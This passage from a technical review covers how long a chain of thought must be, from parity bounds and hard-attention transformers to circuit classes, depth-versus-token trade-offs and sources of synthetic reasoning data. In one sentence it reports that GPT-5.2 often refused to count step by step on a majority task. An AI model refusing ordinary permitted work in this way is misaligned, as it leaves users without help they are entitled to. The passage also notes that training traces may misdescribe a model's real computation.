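At k = 16 the only token is the answer, so the learner must solve the original problem without intermediate steps. The differences are much larger for longer inputs. With 1,000 bits, raising k from 2 to 10 shortens the trace from 999 tokens to 111, but increases the number of possible subsets for the first token from about 500,000 to more than 10²³. The number of examples needed grows only in proportion to k log n, so shortening the trace mostly adds computing time, at least for gradient-based and other statistical query methods.

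Within this family, a richer class of predictors never needs more tokens, because every parity of at most 2 bits is also a parity of at most 4. Many pairs of classes can't be ranked this way, because neither class contains the other. A linear predictor can't compute the parity of two bits in a single token, but it can compute majority, which is 1 if the input has more ones than zeros. A predictor built from parities can't compute majority with any number of tokens, because combining parities only produces another parity. Linear predictors and parities of at most 4 bits both need 5 tokens to compute the parity of 16 bits, but for 1,000 bits linear predictors need about 10 tokens and parities of at most 4 bits need 333.

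### Lower bounds for transformers

Malach's parity results don't cover transformers. When a transformer solves a problem with a chain of thought, this shows only that the chain's length is enough. Proving that no shorter chain would work requires ruling out every possible method. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this for a simplified model in which each attention head attends only to the position with the highest score. Real transformers take a weighted average over many positions.

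The proofs assume that the numbers of layers and heads stay fixed as the input grows. The network can be of any width and can differ for each input length, and the vocabulary can grow with the input. The bounds are for the worst case, so some inputs may need fewer tokens.

| Problem | Tokens needed | Method that achieves or nearly achieves this |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of all N input bits | proportional to N | write the parity so far after each bit |
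| Middle digit of the product of two N-digit binary numbers | at least proportional to N | a Fourier-based method that writes the whole product in about N log N tokens |
| Median of N numbers | proportional to N | list the smaller half in order |
| Whether a path connects two points in a directed network without cycles, with V points and E links | proportional to E log V | search outwards from the starting point |

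The proof for parity has to show that the heads can't take in all the bits indirectly. It isn't enough to point out that every bit matters and a head reads only one position. Every bit also matters when checking whether all the bits are ones, yet a single head can do that by searching for a 0.

Amiri and colleagues do this by fixing some of the input bits to values that attract the heads' attention. Each number inside the network then depends on at most a constant number of the remaining bits. Fixing a few more bits for each written token determines the whole chain of thought, including the answer. If the chain is much shorter than the input, many bits are still free. Flipping one of them changes the parity but not the network's answer, so the network must be wrong on some input.

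The written tokens also have to contain intermediate results. A model with hard attention that writes only dots before its answer cannot compute parity, even with a polynomial number of dots.

Linear predictors, by contrast, need only about log n tokens for parity, because they can add up all the bits at once. An attention head that averages over positions can also combine many bits, so the bound may not apply to real transformers. According to *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), the precision with which the network stores its numbers also matters. If precision stays constant, one forward pass can't compute the parity of long inputs. If precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, parity no longer counts as an inherently serial problem.

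In practice, transformers consistently struggle to learn parity on long inputs without a chain of thought, even though some theoretical versions can compute it in one pass. Amiri and colleagues attribute this to parity's sensitivity. Flipping any bit changes the answer, and a transformer can represent such a function only with very finely tuned weights. This difficulty differs from Malach's because every bit is relevant, so there is no subset to find. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) supports the distinction by bounding the error of transformers that learn this full parity. The bound grows exponentially with input length when the model answers in one pass, but only linearly when it writes intermediate steps.

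Amiri and colleagues also trained transformers on inputs of up to 500 bits. The models learned parity when the training data gave the result after every bit, or only after every second or third bit, but failed when the gaps were larger. A model can skip some steps, but the number of steps it needs still appears to grow with the input. It is an open question whether a more realistic kind of transformer could learn to solve any of the four problems with a chain of thought that grows more slowly than the input.

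### A limit on information instead of attention

Tomlinson and colleagues prove lower bounds on the number of written steps for a model that restricts how much information the network can use for each token. If the text is split in two at any point, the network can use only a fixed number of bits summarizing the first part, and a fixed number of its tokens, when it processes the second. The chain of thought's vocabulary can't be much larger than the input's, because otherwise a single token could store too much.

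Parity is easy under these rules because one bit can summarize the first part of the input, but majority is hard because the summary must include a count, which takes more bits as the input gets longer. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that the number of tokens must grow at least in proportion to the input length for majority, for finding a path in a network, and for deciding whether two numbers in a list, added to the last one, make a multiple of a given number.

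The hard-attention proof also extends to majority, because fixing a tenth of the bits can't decide the outcome. The four kinds of predictor therefore compare as follows:

| Predictor | Tokens for the parity of n bits | Tokens for the majority of n bits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | about log₂ n | 1 |
| Parities of at most k bits | about n/k | impossible |
| Hard-attention transformer | proportional to n | proportional to n |
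| Model with limited information flow | 1 | at least proportional to n |

Tomlinson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on their three problems, with inputs of size 5 to 101. Without reasoning, its accuracy soon fell to the level of guessing as the inputs grew. With reasoning, it was nearly perfect, and the number of tokens grew roughly in proportion to the input size. This fits the theory, but the test measured how many tokens the model used, which may be more than the minimum it needed.

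A second test comes closer to measuring the minimum number of written steps, because it switched off internal reasoning and limited the words in the visible steps. At size 101, 200 words were enough for nearly perfect accuracy on the path and number problems, while limits of 50 and 100 words gave only part of the improvement. The results on the majority problem are uninformative because the model often refused to count step by step.

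### The search for a general measure

Malach hoped for a measure that would predict length complexity the way the VC dimension predicts how many examples a learner needs. Researchers have since found an exact measure only for a special case.

A chain of thought can imitate a program that solves the problem, so the program's running time is an upper limit on the number of written steps needed. This limit can be far too high. For example, a program needs n steps to check that n bits are all ones, but a transformer can do so without any chain of thought. For a lower limit, Tomlinson and colleagues observe that if a forward pass takes about n² steps, a problem that takes time t(n) needs at least about t(n)/n² tokens. This lower limit is rarely useful, because hardly anyone has proved for a specific problem that t(n) must grow faster than n.

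*Ehrenfeucht-Haussler Rank and Chain of Thought* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2025) proves that the number of steps a transformer with one layer and one hard-attention head needs to compute a function is exactly the function's rank, a measure learning theorists already used for decision trees. Suppose you work out the function's value by asking yes-or-no questions, each about whether a particular position in the input contains a particular symbol. Each "yes" adds one point, and each "no" adds none. The rank is the smallest number of points that is enough for every input. One attention step can replace all the questions up to the first "yes", because the head can score every position-symbol pair and pick the highest-scoring one that occurs in the input.

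The parity of n bits has rank n, because every answer could be "yes" and the result would still depend on the last bit. Following a chain of t lookups, where each entry in a list gives the position of the next, takes exactly t steps if the list has more than 2t entries. Using h heads can reduce the number of steps by at most a factor of h, and for lookups in a long enough list, extra heads don't reduce it at all. However, each step in this model feeds back a list of numbers instead of a word, so the rank isn't a count of readable tokens.

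*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) proves a similar bound for one-layer transformers with ordinary attention. To do k successive lookups in an input of length N, such a transformer must write at least k tokens, unless the product of its width, number of heads and numerical precision is at least on the order of N/k⁶.

Most results for deeper networks concern particular problems. In *Chain-of-Thought Shows the Path to a Tree*, Dutta, Chakrabarty and Das (2026) construct a four-layer hard-attention transformer that takes 2n − 1 steps to measure how heavily a tree of n points branches, but a construction gives only an upper limit on the steps needed. *On the Complexity of Determinations* (2026) proposes a lower bound for any model that can't take back a token it has written. The bound is the number of successive commitments the task requires or the number of steps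 the computation itself requires, whichever is larger. The paper relies on earlier results for the second number, so it doesn't provide the measure Malach was looking for.

Researchers have also tried to measure the required length by experiment. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) used 31 prompts that led models to write chains of different lengths. On one question, nearly all chains longer than about 53 tokens gave the correct answer, and the shorter ones didn't. The threshold depends on the question and the model, and finding it requires trying many lengths.

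Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025), in *Critical Thinking*, looked for a property of a task that would predict the best reasoning length. They used tasks solvable by a finite automaton, a machine that reads symbols one at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. The best length grew with the number of steps the automaton had to take, but the number of states made no clear difference. Parity, for instance, needs only two states but takes one step per bit. They then used predicted lengths to filter out answers that were too long or too short, which improved accuracy. The method requires a known number of steps, and most questions outside such experiments don't have one.

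## Trading layers for tokens: what fixed depth can and cannot do

The lower bounds for hard-attention transformers hold for any number of layers, as long as that number stays fixed as the input grows. If the network can get deeper too, a few extra layers can sometimes replace hundreds of written steps, provided the network can combine intermediate results in parallel. Nobody knows how to save nearly as many steps when each one depends on the result of the one before.

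### Circuit depth and three classes of problems

Complexity theorists measure depth with circuits like those in Malach's proof. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which determines how long the computation takes if each gate runs as soon as its inputs are ready.

The following classes all allow the number of gates to grow polynomially with the input length n, but they differ in how deep the circuits may be:

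- TC0 contains the problems that threshold gates can solve in constant depth. Each gate can have any number of inputs, and longer inputs make the circuit larger but not deeper.
- NC1 contains the problems that AND, OR and NOT gates with at most two inputs can solve in depth proportional to log n.
- P contains every problem that a program can solve in polynomial time, however deep the circuit has to be.

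A single threshold gate can compute the majority of 1,000 bits. Two-input gates need at least 10 levels just to connect the output to every bit, because nine levels reach only 512 inputs. Circuits of two-input gates can compute any threshold gate's output in depth proportional to log n, where n is its number of inputs, so NC1 contains TC0. P in turn contains NC1. Many of the results below assume that both containments are strict.

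### Why a single forward pass stays in TC0

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0 when it answers in one pass. They assume that each value inside the network has a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the text. That is enough to store a position in the text, but not the text itself.

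The limit follows because a threshold circuit can compute each layer at a depth that doesn't depend on n. The small network at each position turns one short string of bits into another. A string of c·log₂ n bits has only nᶜ possible values, so a circuit of polynomial size can store the result for every value and look up the right one in constant depth. Attention multiplies, divides and adds values from up to n positions, which threshold circuits can also do in constant depth. A 30-layer network therefore corresponds to 30 blocks of circuit, each of constant depth.

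If P is larger than TC0, no transformer of this kind can solve systems of linear equations of every size in a single pass. Such a transformer may still solve small systems easily, because the theorem only restricts what it can do on large enough inputs. Nobody has worked out how large those inputs must be for a real model.

The assumption about precision matters less than one might expect. Real networks use 16 or 32 bits per number regardless of input length. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed that networks with constant precision that round after every addition, as computers do, stay within AC0, which is TC0 without the threshold gates. For precision that grows with log n, they confirmed the TC0 limit only for fixed-point numbers, which have no exponent. Still, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026)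 concludes that essentially all known results about transformers without a chain of thought tend to put them inside TC0.

Merrill and Sabharwal trace the limit to the parallelism that makes transformers fast to train. Teacher forcing supplies the correct earlier tokens, so a transformer can process every position of a document at the same time, whereas a recurrent network has to go through them in order. They speculate that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits, which they call the parallelism tradeoff. They also consider the possibility that the restriction helps learning by leaving fewer computations to choose from. If they are right about the tradeoff, it would give Cirstea's economic argument a theoretical basis, since developers who want to train on enormous amounts of text would have to accept a weak forward pass.

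### What a longer chain of thought adds

The TC0 limit no longer applies once the network can read its own output. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much a transformer gains from a given number of written steps. The table combines their results with a tighter limit for short chains from Li and colleagues.

| Written steps for an input of length n | Problems a fixed-depth transformer can solve |
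|---|---|
| None | only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | still only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to n | every regular language, and nothing that takes a program much more than n² steps |
| Proportional to n² | also whether a path connects two points in a directed graph |
| Any polynomial in n | exactly the problems in P |

Short chains add little because a circuit can try all of them at once. If the model writes ten tokens, each 0 or 1, there are only 1,024 possible texts. For every token in every text, a circuit can check in parallel whether the network would have written that token after the ones before it. Exactly one text passes every check, and the circuit outputs the answer from that text. When the number of tokens is proportional to log n, the number of possible texts is polynomial in n, so the circuit gets larger but its depth stays constant. With n tokens there are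 at least 2ⁿ texts, too many for a polynomial-size circuit to check. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help. Malach's linear predictors gain more from a short chain, as they do on parity, because they can compute so much less without one.

With n steps, a transformer can recognize any regular language, meaning any language a finite automaton can recognize, by writing the automaton's state after each input symbol. With more steps, it can simulate a Turing machine one written step at a time, reading the tape with the same kind of lookup as Joshi and colleagues' predictor. Attention makes this lookup awkward because an attention head that averages over the machine's past moves gives the machine's tape position divided by the number of tokens. Position 3 therefore appears as 3/10 after ten tokens and as 3/20 after twenty.

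Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by storing a second number beside the first, giving the pairs (3/10, 1/10) and (3/20, 1/20). Both pairs point in the same direction, so they become identical when the network rescales them to the same length, and attention can then match them.

The construction assumes that each head divides its attention equally among the highest-scoring positions, that a token can attend to earlier tokens but not to itself, and that a layer can rescale a selected part of its input instead of all of it. It also assumes that precision grows with the logarithm of the total text length. The limits on what a chain can add also hold for more standard designs. The results for long chains have little direct practical use, since n² steps for a 1,000-token input means a million tokens, and Merrill and Sabharwal consider a polynomial number of passes through a large transformer likely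 to be intractable.

A simulated Turing machine would also be hard for a person to follow. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) had already proved a narrower result closer to ordinary reasoning. It showed that transformers of constant size can solve arithmetic and equation problems by writing out derivations in common mathematical notation. A transformer probably can't solve the arithmetic problem without writing out intermediate steps. For these tasks, at least, the steps that make up for limited depth can be ones a person would recognize.

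### Writing a result resets its depth

Li and colleagues proved that a transformer can compute anything a circuit with T gates can by writing a chain of T tokens. Malach had already proved the same for linear predictors. In Li's construction, each token's position information specifies the type of the next gate and the location of its two inputs. Attention fetches the two values, the feedforward network computes the gate's output, and the model writes that output as a token, so the next step can use all the layers again. This turns a circuit of any depth into a series of shallow steps, although the construction uses a different network for each input length.

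Li and colleagues use the same idea to explain why, in an earlier experiment, models that wrote only dots before answering did no better than models that answered directly. The dots gave the network more passes but carried no results back to the first layer.

Written steps could help by giving the training algorithm more information about the problem or by giving the network more serial computation. To separate these effects in their own experiments, Li and colleagues compared three kinds of training. The first used only the final answers. The second, which they called "hint", added the correct intermediate results as training targets but never gave them to the network as input. In the third, the network wrote the intermediate results and then read them.

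For adding numbers modulo 7, which is a parallel problem, shallow networks with hints did well on inputs of moderate length. For problems that theorists believe to be serial, writing the steps always worked better than hints, and the difference was huge for networks with few layers. On one of these problems, composing permutations of five objects, accuracy without written steps was usually about 20 percent, the same as guessing among five possibilities. The hints did not make up for the missing serial computation.

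Li and colleagues trained a separate network for each input length and tested it on inputs of the same length, so the results don't show whether a network can apply the method to longer problems. Another of their tasks, repeated squaring modulo a prime, isn't quite as serial as it looks. The usual hardness assumption requires a modulus that is hard to factor, and a prime modulus allows a shortcut that the networks evidently didn't learn.

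### Composing 64 permutations

Composing permutations is a good example of the trade-off between sequence length and network depth because there is an efficient method that relies on each. Suppose five cups stand in a row, and each of 64 instructions rearranges them using one of the 120 possible permutations. The task is to find the final order.

A model can write the order of the cups after each instruction. Each step needs only the previous order and the next instruction, so a network of fixed depth can compute each step, but 64 instructions take about 64 written steps.

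A network can also combine instructions before computing where the cups are. With three cups, "swap the first two" followed by "swap the last two" changes ABC to BAC and then to BCA, which is the same as the single instruction "move the first cup to the end". The instructions have to stay in order, because swapping the last two cups first gives CAB, but they can be grouped in any way. The network can therefore combine the first instruction with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, all at the same time. Each round halves the number of instructions, from 64 to 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and finally 1, so six rounds are enough.

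Both methods perform 63 compositions, each of two permutations. Pairing is faster because up to 32 compositions happen at once, but longer lists need more depth. A 1986 theorem used by Li and colleagues shows why this is probably unavoidable. Any problem in NC1 can be converted into composing permutations of five objects, so if a transformer with fixed depth and logarithmic precision could compose arbitrarily long lists in one pass, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class.

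Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, turned the pairing method into a transformer. Their construction recognizes any regular language on inputs of length n with

4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

layers, where ⌈log₂ n⌉ is the number of rounds. Checking the result of 64 permutations therefore takes 29 layers. They also trained ordinary transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million lists of permutations, and recorded how far into a list each network stayed at least 95 percent accurate. The best networks at each depth closely followed the formula d = 4.8·log₂ n − 15.8, where d is the number of layers.

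| Permutations | Written steps at fixed depth | Rounds of pairing | Layers in the construction | Layers according to the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | 6 | 29 | 13 |
| 256 | 256 | 8 | 37 | 23 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 10 | 45 | 32 (extrapolated) |

Doubling the length of the list doubles the number of written steps, but adds only four layers to the construction and about five to the trained networks. The trained networks needed fewer layers overall than the construction, which is only one way to do the task. The similar increases in depth suggest that training can find a method that scales like pairing. However, the training data gave the correct result after every permutation, as in Li and colleagues' hints, and training on final answers alone might not have led to the same method.

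Widening the network helped far less. At six layers, each doubling of the width let the network handle only about seven more permutations. If that trend continued well beyond the widths in the experiment, a six-layer network would need about 26,000 numbers per token to handle 64 permutations, compared with the 512 that the deeper networks used.

A model can also combine the two methods. Suppose its layers can compose eight permutations in one pass, which takes 17 layers by Merrill and Sabharwal's formula. The first written token could cover eight instructions, and each later one could combine the previous result with the next seven. A task with 64 instructions would then take nine written steps instead of 64, ignoring any layers needed to find the right instructions. Four more layers would roughly halve the number of steps again. A long chain of thought may therefore skip many steps that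 the network is deep enough to do internally.

### Networks whose depth grows with the input

Merrill and Sabharwal also constructed a looped transformer for regular languages, which uses the same weights for inputs of every length. It repeats a block of eight layers once per round and finishes with nine more. For 64 permutations, the data pass through 57 layers, but the network stores the weights of only 17. This construction is less efficient than the ordinary one because the repeated layers must compute which round they are in and erase old results before storing new ones.

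The looped construction makes the parallelism tradeoff less strict. A fixed number of layers keeps a network in TC0, but letting the number grow with log n is probably enough to take it outside that class. Because log n grows so slowly, going from a thousand tokens to a million adds only ten rounds. Developers could add this much depth and still process all positions of a document in parallel.

The same doubling works for finding a path in a graph. The network first records which points are directly linked. In each later round, it joins paths that meet, such as one from A to B and one from B to C, which doubles the length of the paths it can find. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that a graph with 128 points takes 32 layers, and that 80 layers are enough for about 2 billion points.

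But the construction needs n³ padding tokens, which are blank positions that give the network more room to work in parallel. That is about 2 million tokens for 128 points and about 10²⁸ for 2 billion points. At the larger size, the number of tokens would limit the network in practice before its depth did. Padding also can't replace depth. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a fixed-depth transformer stays in TC0 even with a polynomial number of padding tokens.

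They conclude that depth is more efficient than a chain of thought for these problems, but they prove a smaller gap than the permutation example suggests. Their theorem shows that the number of written steps has to grow faster than log n if TC0 and NC1 differ, which doesn't rule out a chain of (log n)² tokens. For hard-attention transformers, the earlier bound on parity implies that the number of tokens has to grow in proportion to n, because parity is a special case of composing permutations in which each 1 swaps two objects and each 0 leaves them alone.

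Extra depth does not save as much on every problem. A model can evaluate a circuit by writing down the value of each gate in turn, but if the gates form a long chain, there is no obvious way to pair them up. Evaluating circuits is as hard as any problem in P. If it could be done at a depth proportional to some fixed power of log n, then every problem in P would have a similarly fast parallel solution, which most theorists doubt. For such problems, replacing 64 written steps may take close to 64 rounds of computation in the layers.

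A looped transformer can still do these computations without writing anything if it runs for enough rounds. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) treats a chain of thought as a loop that produces one new token per round. A looped transformer can instead update many internal "thoughts" at once, and in theory it can imitate a chain of thought by updating only one per round. In terms of computing power, it has to write out a long serial computation only if developers limit the number of loops.

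Looped transformers and chain of thought also differ in memory and randomness. *To CoT or To Loop* (2025) defines a looped transformer as working on a fixed number of positions. Each token written in a chain of thought adds a position, which gives the model more memory. The paper also distinguishes deterministic calculations from probabilistic problems such as approximate counting and sampling. A model that writes out its steps can choose at random among likely tokens and build on its choice, while a loop that repeats fixed arithmetic has no source of randomness of its own.

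### Which limits depend on unproved conjectures

The claim that a fixed-depth transformer can't compose arbitrarily many permutations in one pass depends on a conjecture only if the network's precision grows with the input length. With constant precision, the claim follows from Li and colleagues' result, because the problem is known to lie outside AC0. With logarithmic precision, it depends on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 are different. The claims about linear equations and circuit evaluation depend on the conjecture that P is larger than TC0 or, for networks whose depth grows slowly, that P contains problems with no fast parallel solution.

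AI systems settled several major questions in complexity theory in autumn 2026, but probably not these. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of OpenAI's results up to October 7, lists a proof that L = BPL, which means that randomness adds no power to programs with very little memory. It doesn't list a proof that TC0 and NC1 differ.

In November, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which separates two classes of polynomials by how many additions and multiplications they need. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained in his blog post *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the result does not imply the corresponding separation for circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, and provides no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes.

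Complexity theorists disagree about how soon such a technique will arrive. On November 25, Aaronson wrote that he now felt a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far" (*HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, 2026). On December 3, Fortnow advised readers not to expect one soon (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026). Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not by itself show that TC0 and NC1 differ.

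Widely used conjectures can also turn out to be false. Researchers had derived many hardness results from the exponential-time hypothesis, under which any algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, needs time exponential in the number of variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes a proof, released by OpenAI in October, that refutes the hypothesis by giving a faster algorithm.

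A proof that TC0 equals NC1 would also be a surprise, and it would change the theory of what a forward pass can compute. Li and colleagues proved that fixed-depth transformers with logarithmic precision can compute everything in TC0 if their width may grow polynomially. If the two classes were equal, such a network could compose a list of permutations of any length in one pass. But the network might have to be impractically wide, and the experiments on trained models would still favour depth.

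### What a token costs and what a layer costs

A written step takes longer than an extra layer because the model has to run all its layers for each token. By Merrill and Sabharwal's formula, a network that composes two permutations at a time needs nine layers. Writing 64 tokens would take 64 passes through those nine layers, or 576 layers in sequence, while the 29-layer network answers in one pass. If each layer takes the same time, the deeper network is about 20 times faster.

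The 29-layer network saves time by using more hardware at once, but it does more work. It runs every layer at all 64 input positions, for 1,856 layer operations. The nine-layer network runs at about 128 positions, counting both the input and the written steps, for about 1,150 layer operations.

In a general-purpose model, an ordinary extra layer runs for every token of every answer, including the easy ones. The model can skip written steps when a question doesn't need them. A looped transformer can have some of the same flexibility if it varies how many times it repeats its layers.

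The memory needed for extra layers and extra tokens depends on how many people use the model. In a conventional transformer with 32 layers that represents each token as 4,096 16-bit numbers, each layer has about 200 million weights, which take up 400 megabytes. While the model writes, it also stores two lists of numbers per layer for every earlier token, for attention to reuse. Across all layers, these lists take about half a megabyte per token, so the weights of one extra layer take as much memory as roughly 770 tokens of text. But all users can share the weights, while each conversation needs its own lists. Many models reduce this storage by letting several attention heads share the lists. Looping saves weights, but each round normally produces new lists to store.

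A written token also carries at most 17 bits back to the first layer, while the numbers for one position in the same network occupy 65,536 bits. How much this matters depends on the problem. The order of five cups takes about 7 bits, so one token can carry the entire intermediate result. A record of which points in a 128-point graph the search has reached can take 128 bits, which requires at least eight tokens. A model may also hold several promising options in its internal numbers, and writing one down commits it to that option unless it uses more tokens for the others.

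Written steps are slow in use, but faster training partly makes up for this. If the training data contain the correct steps, teacher forcing lets the network practise all 64 in parallel, so the sequential part of the computation is only as long as one pass. Extra layers or loops make every training pass longer. A recurrent design that carries hidden numbers from one token to the next is slower still, because nobody can supply the correct hidden numbers in advance.

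Reinforcement learning loses much of this advantage. The model has to generate each chain of thought token by token before the developer can reward the answer, so long chains slow training as well as inference. Developers can avoid that delay only if they already have suitable reasoning steps to train on.

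## How synthetic chain-of-thought data is made and what it teaches

In Malach's proof, the training traces come from a predictor that already computes the function, so the learner can reproduce every step exactly. In practice, developers get traces from human writers, programs, stronger models or the model they are training. What a trace records depends on its source, and no source guarantees that the trained model will compute its answers the way its text describes.

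### Thoughts written by people

In November 2021, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, offered prizes for a dataset of human thoughts through its Visible Thoughts Project. MIRI hypothesized that training language models to write down thoughts would make the models easier to understand. MIRI (2021) asked for interactive stories, in which a player types actions and a narrator describes what happens. Before each passage, the writer would note what the characters know, where the tension lies and which facts to remember.

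In MIRI's sample, the player is a new student at a magical academy and hears a shout. According to the thoughts, a fire mage called Morven has found a zombie and will attack it with fire, and the player's roommate recognizes the voice but knows nothing about the zombie. In the next passage, the roommate says he hopes Morven won't set the academy on fire.

MIRI estimated that one story of 1,000 steps would contain about 300,000 words, mostly thoughts, and take a skilled author two months. It guessed that training would need about 100 stories, or 20 years of writing. It offered $20,000 for each of the first ten stories and $1 million for a further hundred.

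MIRI planned to train a model to predict the thoughts from the story so far, and then to predict the next passage from both. It wanted readers to be able to predict the story from the thoughts, and to change the story by editing them. This is a demanding test because the passage must depend on the thoughts. But the thoughts record only what an author notices while writing, and MIRI left open how the model would produce its own thoughts internally.

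MIRI closed the project in May 2024. According to its *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI had hoped to get a new type of dataset and to find someone who could build an organization to produce it, but neither happened. Meanwhile, the field had moved on. The outcome shows how hard such data are to collect, but it doesn't test the hypothesis.

### Programs that log their steps

A correct program can produce an almost unlimited number of traces without mistakes. Nye and colleagues used such traces for addition, and Malach used them in a multiplication experiment. However, somebody has to design the steps for each new task.

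To find a more general format, Nye and colleagues logged the execution of Python code, listing the value of every variable after each line ran. They fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on 400 short artificial programs with loops and conditions. On 200 new programs, the model predicted the result correctly 41.5 percent of the time when it wrote the log first and 20 percent when it answered directly. Programs the model wrote itself were also useful training data, because Python can log what a program does even if the program doesn't do what was intended.

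Such a log records the program's state after each operation. A network that derives each line from the previous one computes the same function as the program at each step, although its layers may compute it differently. But the format doesn't force the network to use the log, and training on the log can still succeed if the network reaches the answer another way.

### Traces from a stronger model

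Most tasks have no program whose steps can be logged, but a stronger model may be able to write out a solution. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 17,000 solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The Qwen model's score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, rose from 16.7 to 56.7 percent. Updating fewer than 5 percent of the weights produced similar gains. The researchers infer that the model acquired little new knowledge and mainly learned a pattern of reasoning, in which it tries an approach, checks it and goes back if necessary.

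These traces are text that helped a different network. A larger teacher may do several operations in its layers between one sentence and the next, and a smaller student may need to write them out. The traces may also misdescribe the teacher's computation, and the usual filter doesn't catch this because it checks only the final answer.

### A model's own successful attempts

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a model on its own reasoning. They gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, ten worked examples and had it attempt thousands of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. They kept the attempts with correct answers, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the process with the improved model. Accuracy rose from 36.6 percent with the worked examples alone to 72.5 percent, compared with 60 percent for a model fine-tuned to answer directly.

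When the model failed a question, Zelikman and colleagues told it the answer and asked for reasoning that led there. They then removed the hint and trained the model on this reasoning as if it had found the answer unaided. These traces are arguments for a known conclusion and don't record how anyone reached it. They were still useful in a separate experiment on addition, where accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1 percent to 32 percent after one round.

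A model's own traces suit it in one respect, because its own layers produced every token. But when a question has only five options, a correct answer is weak evidence of correct reasoning, since guessing succeeds a fifth of the time. Some of the correct answers came with reasoning that only restated the question. Zelikman and colleagues also generated more varied attempts by choosing tokens more randomly. This produced more attempts that reached the correct answer through faulty reasoning. On addition problems, the written steps became meaningless and the model stopped improving.

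In a survey, 20 crowdworkers tended to prefer the trained model's explanations to ones that people had written for an earlier dataset. Zelikman and colleagues took this as a sign that it is hard to get good explanations from people, not that the model reasoned at a human level.

### Facts that never appear together

One reason written steps help is that network depth is limited. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, found another in the training data. An encyclopedia's article on France names the capital and its article on Paris describes the climate, but perhaps neither gives both facts. When asked about the climate of France's capital, a model that first writes "Paris" can connect the two facts even though it has only seen them separately.

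They prove this for a chain of variables in which each depends only on the one before, and the training data contain only neighbouring pairs. The proof assumes that training also pulls every estimate slightly towards treating all values as equally likely. For two variables that never appear together, nothing counteracts this pull, so the direct estimate for a yes-or-no variable is 50 percent even if the true probability is 90 percent. Going through the intermediate variables gives a weighted average of the true probability and 50 percent. If the true probability has a weight of 0.8, the estimate is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82 percent.

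Prystawski and colleagues then trained small transformers on samples from networks of 100 yes-or-no variables. Each sample showed a group of closely linked variables, and some strongly related pairs never appeared together. The models estimated the relationships in these pairs much more accurately after generating the variables in between, and they usually picked useful ones without being told which to use. Generating irrelevant variables didn't improve the estimates. Intermediate steps also didn't help much when the samples showed nearly all the variables at once. For pairs that had appeared together, direct estimates were already almost perfect.

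None of the training samples contained a worked solution, but overlapping pieces of information were enough for the model to build its own chains. A model that saw almost complete samples, including the pairs in question, needed more than three times as much training to reach the same accuracy by answering directly. Prystawski and colleagues suggest that developers could design datasets this way, with tightly connected groups of facts that together cover a subject.

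### Why longer traces can teach better

Even when a program logs perfect steps, developers have to choose which ones to log and in what order. Alberghi, Demyanenko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning*, studied this choice with shortest-path problems. Their graphs had up to seven layers of points, with up to six points in each inner layer, and a weight on every link. A transformer with 3 layers and 28.5 million parameters had to find the path from start to end with the lowest total weight.

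Suppose the links and costs are S–A 3, S–B 1, A–C 1, B–C 2 and C–T 1. The cheapest path from S to T goes through B and C and costs 4. A program can find it in different orders:

| Step | Layer by layer | Depth first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S–A: 3 | S–A: 3 |
| 2 | S–B: 1 | S–A–C: 4 |
| 3 | S–A–C: 4 | S–A–C–T: 5 |
| 4 | S–B–C: 3 | S–B: 1 |
| 5 | S–B–C–T: 4 | S–B–C: 3 |
| 6 | | S–B–C–T: 4 |

The layer-by-layer method is efficient because it finds the best route to each point before going further. The depth-first method follows one path to the end, then has to redo part of the work when it finds a better route to C. On the study's graphs, the depth-first traces averaged 58 steps and the layer-by-layer traces averaged 33.

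The models trained on depth-first traces nevertheless found the lowest-weight path more often on new graphs. They did so even when both groups trained on the same number of tokens, which gave the depth-first models about a third fewer graphs to train on. The gap was larger when both groups trained on the same number of graphs.

Accuracy followed the model's confidence in its next token. In a depth-first trace, most steps extend the path in the line above, so the next token is easier to predict. Trace length alone does not explain the differences in accuracy. When Alberghi and colleagues wrote every step of the efficient trace twice, the traces became longer than the depth-first ones, but accuracy fell slightly. Choosing the next path at random gave traces of intermediate length and the worst results of the three orders.

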